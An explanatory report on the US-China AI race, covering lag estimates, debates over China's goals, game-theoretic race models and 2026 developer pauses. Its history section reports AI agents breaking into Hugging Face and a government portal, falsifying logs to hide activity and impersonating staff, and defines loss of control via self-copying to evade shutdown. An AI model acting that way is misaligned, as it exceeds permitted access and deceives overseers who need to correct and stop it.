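# The US-China AI race: whether it can be avoided, and what individuals can do

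## What is the US-China AI race, and where do the two countries stand?

The US-China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems and to gain economic and military power from them. A handful of companies in each country build these systems, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national strength. Many researchers, officials and company leaders think this competition raises the risk of a catastrophe, because a developer that fears falling behind has less reason to stop and test its systems. At the end of 2026, most careful estimates put the best Chinese models somewhat more than half a year behind the best American ones.

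### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was frontier AI in 2023 but is now far behind the most capable models.

A model's capability depends heavily on compute, the processing power used to train and run it, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The two countries have very unequal amounts of compute. For example, a data centre that the Chinese company Huawei built in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published this estimate in a November report listed in *Our latest work*.

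Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. For example, it would design chips better than the best chip designers and plan military campaigns better than the best generals. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, more loosely to mean AI in general, so an American official who speaks of an SI incident may mean a fault in a system that already exists.

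Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, an AI system could copy itself to servers around the world and keep running after its developer tried to shut it down.

The last two terms come from the study of international relations. An arms race is a contest in which each rival builds up its capabilities because the other does, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. For instance, the US government describes its limits on chip sales as protection against China's military, while the Chinese government sees them as an attempt to hold China back and spends more on its own chips. A security dilemma is one explanation for why an arms race can continue even if neither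 side wants a fight.

### Three contests under one name

"The AI race" can mean the competition to build the most capable models, to develop military uses of AI, or to supply the AI that the world's businesses and households use. This report focuses on the first and discusses military uses where they bear on war.

The US and China are also competing over military AI. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, citing China's advantage in numbers. China's 2019 defence white paper had already described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Neither effort necessarily needs the most capable general-purpose model. A drone that can find its target without a radio link, for example, may run on a much smaller one.

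A model can trail the frontier and still win customers if it is cheaper. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg Businessweek piece, describes a test in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for a fictional coffee shop from the same instructions. Most of the sites worked fully, but their costs differed widely. Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, cost $48.99, while Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, cost $11.91 and a model from Alibaba cost $4.08. Low prices are not unique to Chinese models, since OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have all adopted Chinese models. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from Shanghai's MiniMax, though its founder says he would use Anthropic if cost didn't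 matter.

Treating the contests as one causes confusion about who is ahead. Zilan Qian's December 2026 essay, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, sorts the usual evidence that China is winning into inputs to AI progress, such as talent, data and electricity, and results of that progress, such as sales and use. She argues that much of this evidence has little bearing on who has the best model. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of what China consumes, and more power can't make up for missing chips. Qian wants to answer an objection to regulating the speed of AI development, so a reader may discount her conclusion, but the distinction still holds. Someone who thinks adoption matters more than having the best model should say so and measure adoption.

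### Who is racing

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which some reports now call SpaceXAI. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. American companies tend to keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only over the internet, whereas nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

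Governments fund, restrict and protect these companies, sometimes all at once. Both states have put tens of billions of dollars into domestic chipmaking, the United States through the CHIPS Act of 2022 and China through state-backed investment funds. Governments can also restrict their own country's leading companies. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still arguing over how to release two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns.

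Protection mostly means trying to keep the rival out. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Several leading Chinese labs dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article describes tighter American rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese firms.

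### How the contest took shape

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. American officials have cited it ever since as proof of China's intentions. The plan is decent evidence only of those intentions, and Qian complains that observers regularly mistake ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements.

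On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. These export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad) were the largest early US move in the race, and the government has revised them several times since. Less than two months after the first controls, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the general public in both countries became interested in AI.

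On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. It came close to the best American systems at a much lower price. Share prices fell around the world. R1 was a shock partly because it seemed to have needed so little compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took about a fifth of the training compute of GPT-4, a weaker model almost two years older. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley had assumed that the chip controls would keep China further behind.

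The argument changed again in 2026, this time because of what American AI agents did. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, citing Reuters. VOA also reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In October, agents in a test involving another firm, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data. In all these cases agents reached outside systems without permission, which is one element of a loss of control, but public accounts indicate that people could still stop them, so control was not fully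 lost.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some form of slowdown. The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but El Financiero noted in October that neither seemed willing to back a slowdown.

### The measured lag

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese AI models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the very front during that period came from the United States.

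Epoch converts test scores into a lag in months by comparing when American and Chinese models reached the same level. It combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day on which the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The time between the two dates is that day's lag, and the headline figure is the average over all days. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis that uses a similar method, gives an example. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, so the gap on that day was about 4.3 months.

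Under Epoch's method, the lag can grow by a day every day between Chinese releases, then drop suddenly when a better Chinese model appears. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April of that year, so the gap stood at more than eight months. Because the lag depends partly on the date chosen, the average is a better guide than any single reading.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) offers a check by a different route. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. It borrowed its technique from the statistics of school examinations, with models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

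p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. Fitting this equation to the results gives each model one ability score, which CAISI reports on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were roughly twelve times as high. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

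CAISI is hardly neutral, since part of its job, according to its parent agency NIST, is to help "secure and advance American leadership in AI". By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 is level with American models only two months old. Still, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, included two that are not public, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Its estimate is also close to Epoch's. This is reasonable evidence that the lag is real, though the estimate could be off by a month or two in either direction.

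Other reports say that the gap has nearly vanished. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the difference at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. These figures compare test scores, and a small difference in scores can correspond to a long lag in time. If both models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores will be close even if one model is much more capable. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but they scored 44% and 78% respectively on a non-public programming test.

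The claim that China had caught up looked strongest in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a public text ranking, at 40% lower cost. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third. By mid-September it was ninth, The Korea Times reported, because American companies had released newer models. Epoch AI has also found that open-weight models trail closed ones by less in 2026, averaging four months since January. That is only a rough measure of the gap between the countries, but it suggests that China gained ground for part of the year.

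China seems to have lost some ground since. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that slightly lowered Chinese models' scores. Tom's Hardware, which reports these scores, cites an Epoch estimate that two slightly older models were six to seven months apart, and speculates that the gap could reach nine months.

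All the estimates in months count from the day a model becomes public, which probably makes China look closer to the US than it is. American companies often use their most capable models internally for months before release, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, as an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out. The article suggests adding about two months to the American lead, which would raise Epoch's estimate from seven months to nine. A correction in that direction is plausible, but the two-month figure is a personal estimate, and outsiders have no good way to check what either side is using internally.

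## Are the two countries racing towards the same goal?

Several American AI companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most mental tasks, and then superintelligence. Researchers disagree about whether China shares that aim. A Chinese model can be seven months behind the best American one even if the Chinese government isn't pursuing AGI or superintelligence. The disagreement matters because the usual argument for the US moving quickly is that China would otherwise build these systems first.

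The public evidence suggests that China's laboratories and its government want somewhat different things. Some leading labs openly want AGI, while the state mostly wants AI used across the economy and enough domestically made chips to stop depending on the United States. There is no public evidence of a Chinese government project to build superintelligence.

### The claim that the race is a fiction

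Warnings about race rhetoric began soon after the rhetoric itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric had some basis in fact, including China's ambitious national goals.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win (reproduced in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future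 of AI*, 2025). He says the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, call rivalry between the two countries inevitable for now. But they argue that the Chinese government had not made AGI a national priority or put major money into anything like the Manhattan Project, and that most of its influential advisers doubted AGI was close.

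### How the idea took hold in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces the race argument back to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website.

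*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must keep rules to a minimum because nothing matters more than outrunning its rival. The paper finds that officials and companies in China also use national-security rhetoric this way, which is some evidence against the idea that only Americans talk up the race.

People who wanted less regulation spread the idea, but so did some of the officials and policy groups behind the 2022 chip controls. These officials and groups feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all others. Two of the groups that Transformer names, the research organisations CSET and RAND, had funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also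 Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The chipmaker Nvidia cited the same race to argue for the opposite policy, saying America wins by selling its technology to the world.

We can't tell what China wants from the history of lobbying. An idea that can justify both selling chips to China and refusing to sell them is clearly useful to lobbyists, but a company can profit from a claim that is true. The sceptical sources are also less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work.

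The sceptics' best example is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024 its top recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's report is almost 800 pages long but contains no evidence for that claim, and it mentions AGI only where it recommends racing for it. It also refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. This doesn't prove Helberg wrong, but a commission whose job is to study China ought to have found the evidence if it was easy to find.

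The commission's public emphasis has since moved. Its priorities for 2025 began with a new agency for export controls and sanctions and included a national goal for quantum computing, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It put a recommendation on AI and other advanced technologies in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether it still recommends the AGI programme. In August 2026 it published a brief on China's data strategy. According to Qazinform's summary, *How China’s data strategy could reshape the AI race*, the commission saw China's advantage in factory and robot data, which is close to what the sceptics had been saying.

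The American government's goal is not clear either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the administration's AI chief, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. It is more accurate to say that American companies are racing towards superintelligence and their government supports them for a mixture of reasons.

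### What China says it wants, and what it does

China's main official plans are about using AI. Under the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, the government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% uptake by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, points out that it is unclear what counts as uptake. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the initiative.

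The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, five times as often as the previous plan. That count comes from OBOZ.UA's *Ставка не на первенство*, which summarises VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026). The plan includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is a weaker promise than it seems in English, because the Chinese term also means "general-purpose AI" and suggests a technology with many uses. China also has ordinary reasons to prefer adoption, since its population has shrunk for four years in a row and its leaders hope that automation will help.

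Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Some now talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to him to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. He may be right about their beliefs, but a lab that automated its own research could go well past human-level AI even if its managers hadn't planned to.

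Sceptics reply that Chinese labs spend far too little to be serious about AGI. Transformer notes that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because a lab that can't get chips and a lab that doesn't want AGI would both spend little on chips. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, a speaker quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Chinese labs' low spending might therefore reflect American export controls more than the labs' goals.

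The state is paying for more than adoption. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI and robotics. In 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its chips, and UTS (2025), an Australian university, expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency afterwards. The commission's 2026 report describes the Chinese military as actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. But an army can want advanced chips for targeting or cyberattacks without wanting superintelligence.

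Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. This was the most direct official statement of the rivalry. China's leaders care about the frontier and want to catch up with the United States, and Mint found no willingness to slow down first.

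At least some people near the top of the Chinese system have considered the possibility of superintelligence, so unfamiliarity with the idea can't explain why China has no visible programme to build it either. China's internet regulator warned in 2025 of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence". On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs describes. These people may think superintelligence is distant or out of reach, or the government may be pursuing it in secret.

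A secret Chinese project is the hardest possibility to rule out, since the original Manhattan Project didn't appear in public plans either. The best available test is whether China is gathering its chips in one place. A government short of chips and determined to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to do this, but Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that the new Five-Year Plan centralises control over where companies build data centres, but that is different from pooling their chips for one project. A large secret programme therefore looks unlikely, though a small one could easily escape notice.

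### How a mistaken belief could come true

A mistaken belief about China's goal could start a security dilemma. Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China is racing for superintelligence, so they cut off its access to chips and urge American companies to go faster. Chinese officials can see these actions but not the motives behind them, and conclude that the United States wants to keep China weak. To protect themselves, they put more money into chips and frontier models. American analysts then take this spending as evidence that the original belief was right.

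Parts of this have already happened. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to the fear that China would reach AGI first. The October 2022 chip controls followed. Xi Jinping has since pressed for a self-sufficient AI industry and complained of countries "overstretching the national security concept", which Mint interprets as criticism of the controls. Phenomenal World (2025) says the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have held it back. In 2026 the commission described China's efforts to get around the controls, and the Commerce Department wrote another rule to stop them. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this pattern a "snowball effect".

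Arguments inside each country can have the same effect. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one anecdote, retold by Transformer, but it is plausible, because a Chinese official who proposes limits has to explain why China should accept them while its rival promises to win.

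Still, American actions don't fully explain China's choices. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have wanted its own chips anyway. After four years of controls, its visible response has been more chips and wider adoption of AI, and there is no sign so far of a national superintelligence project.

### Is this another missile gap?

Sceptics often compare the AI race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. It based the forecast on what Soviet factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. American spy satellites then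 began to photograph Soviet territory, and by September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

The Air Force confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it had decided to build. Anyone who counts China's engineers and power stations and concludes that it must be racing for superintelligence makes the same error. The Air Force also wanted missiles of its own, and its estimates were well above those of Army and Navy intelligence. The false alarm may also have done harm. The United States built about a thousand missiles, and by around 1970 the Soviet Union had more. Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one.

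But the missile gap was a mistake about the number of missiles, which satellite photographs could correct. No photograph can show whether a government wants superintelligence. Public tests of China's models also show that its capabilities are real. And intelligence agencies sometimes underestimate a rival. In August 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that same month. The missile gap is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that a rival is always weaker than it looks.

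### If only one side is racing for superintelligence

If American companies are the only ones racing for superintelligence, most of the pressure on them comes from each other. OpenAI would still worry about losing to Anthropic even if China stopped developing AI, so an agreement with Beijing would not be enough to slow the American companies down. It would also be misleading to justify their speed by citing a Chinese state project that nobody has found.

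China could still get close to superintelligence without deciding to pursue it. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that AI knowledge is so easy to copy that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If American labs keep advancing and Chinese labs keep following, both could get there. Rendall and colleagues add that China may come to feel it has to race if the narrative of a race takes hold, so American behaviour could affect whether that happens.

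The clearest sign that China had shifted towards racing for AGI would be the government taking chips from many companies and giving them to one or two labs, or setting a budget and a date for AGI. Another sign would be the leading labs no longer publishing their best models, on government orders. Chinese authorities have reportedly told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, but their stated worry was that the Americans might detain them or press them for confidential information, and a government could have that worry even if it only wanted to protect ordinary trade secrets. A Chinese model that beat every American one would be more ambiguous evidence, because a private lab could build it while the government still cared mostly about using AI in factories.

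## Does racing make a loss of control over AI more likely?

Racing probably makes a loss of control more likely, because safety work takes time and a developer that fears losing has a reason to do less of it. The size of the effect is unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, citing its competitors, yet that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training. Most of the pressure on American developers seems to come from other American developers, while the rivalry with China mainly gives their government a reason not to restrain them.

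### Why a race could weaken safety

A developer can test whether a new model stays within its instructions, keep it off the internet, and delay its release until engineers have fixed any problems found in testing. These precautions take staff, chips and time that could go into the next model. If a rival is close behind, a delay of a few weeks may let it take the lead.

A company worried about losing the race is most likely to cut precautions that mostly benefit other people. Customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, so a company that prevents this will sell more. But if a company lost control of an AI system, much of the harm would fall on outsiders, whereas the company alone would profit from having built the system first.

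### A simple model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

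The result depends on three numbers: the number of teams (n), the spread of their capabilities (μ) and their enmity (e), which is how much a team minds a rival's victory. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

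In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it s − s(1 − e) = se. The benefit of cutting the corner is therefore

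ε × se/μ.

But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The cost is

ε × 1/n.

The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone, when the benefit equals the cost. Setting se/μ = 1/n gives

s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If e falls to 0.5, both teams choose s = 1 and the risk is zero. Adding teams raises the risk. With five teams and e = 1, s falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

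These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes any team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a lower score, and nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence completely safe at any speed. The model is still useful for showing the direction of each effect. Risk rises with the number of teams and with how much they fear each other's victory, and it falls when skill matters more than risk-taking.

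### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The most surprising result is that the teams are safest when they know nothing about their capabilities. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

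A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When both teams' capabilities are public, disaster is more likely when the race is close. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to it, so it has no reason to overtake. But if the leader is ahead by only 0.1, the highest safety level it can choose without being overtaken is 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

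Teams can react to a close race only if they know they are in one. In 2026 developers know this because anyone can look up how rival models score. Keeping capabilities secret would not be an easy fix because, according to the paper, secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

Later work suggests that better information can make a race safer. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. In their model, public information is safer than private information unless even a small lead makes victory much more likely. If American officials overestimate how hard China is trying to build superintelligence, better information about China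 would probably make them more careful.

### When the follower takes the risks

In the 2013 model with public information, a narrow gap is always more dangerous than a wide one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) qualifies this result with a model in which two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, each state decides whether to use the technology now or wait to understand it better, and a disaster harms both.

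If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is very weak, the follower waits, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. But if the states are very hostile and the follower is nearly as capable as the leader, it will gamble on an unsafe version of the AI because it has little chance of winning otherwise. The shared risk then falls when the follower catches up.

China trails by about seven months on average, so it is a capable follower. Which case applies depends on how much its leaders would mind an American victory. China has no visible superintelligence project, which suggests that its leaders don't yet see an American victory as close to a catastrophe, but an American campaign to keep China behind could change their minds.

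*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns safety researchers that making a technology safer can lead states to use versions they would otherwise have held back, which can cancel out the improvement or even raise the overall risk. For example, with a better tool for monitoring AI agents, a company might give them access to systems it had previously kept closed. The tool still has value, but a developer under pressure may trade some of the added safety for speed.

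In all these models, being first brings a large prize. If a rival can copy most of the leader's work within months, the prize is smaller and there is less reason to take risks to get it. But a developer that expects its AI to speed up its research would still see a large prize, since even a short lead could then grow.

### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race by having 338 participants play a two-player game. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

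The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and people often chose Unsafe even at 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

When a player was level with their opponent and had just played Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who were ahead also tended to take fewer risks than players who were behind, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis (p = 0.048 in one, p = 0.113 in the other).

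This is some evidence that recklessness is contagious, though the researchers only looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed. The experiment also can't show whether racing makes people less careful, because every participant was in a race and there was no comparison group working alone. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control over AI could hurt everyone, including a rival who had been careful.

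### Anthropic's dropped promise

The best real example of competition weakening a safety measure is Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which could have required it to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed that general promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead". It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all frontier competitors can make a similar argument for safety.

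Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

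The 2013 model doesn't fully support this reasoning. If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both have a safety level of 0.5, and one switches to total safety while the other changes nothing, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%. But the overall risk of disaster also falls, from 50% to about 44%, because the careful team still wins occasionally. To conclude that a lone pause makes the world less safe, Anthropic must also claim that its research and influence do a lot of good only while it stays near the front. That may be true, but it is convenient for Anthropic to believe, because the company wants to stay near the front.

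The old promise may have been weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and Anthropic aims to have outsiders review these reports. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

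So the public lost a promise because of competition. It is harder to say whether any model became less safe as a result. Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses and the others carry on, had not yet arisen.

### The pauses of 2026

The events of August and September 2026 suggest that racing doesn't always override caution. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside companies' systems, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

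OpenAI went further in September. After more incidents, it said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools, the Associated Press reported. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI gave up a product launch during a close contest, which is evidence that competition doesn't make companies disregard safety entirely.

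The August pauses are weaker evidence that the companies would stop before an accident, because both companies had already been embarrassed by break-ins when they paused. They also paused at around the same time, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. The pauses known to have ended were short. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of China's average lag, so a pause of that length took little from OpenAI's lead over China, whatever its effect on OpenAI's position against Anthropic or Google.

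We also can't know how careful these companies would have been without rivals. OpenAI might have paused for two months instead of two weeks, or tested its agents more thoroughly before July. One hint that rivals mattered is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in September that the company was considering slowing down and hoped its competitors would do the same, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*.

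### China as a reason not to regulate

Unlike companies, which mostly talk about competitors, President Trump talks about China. In November 2026, a CBS interviewer asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead. He said that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, but that he didn't want rules to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

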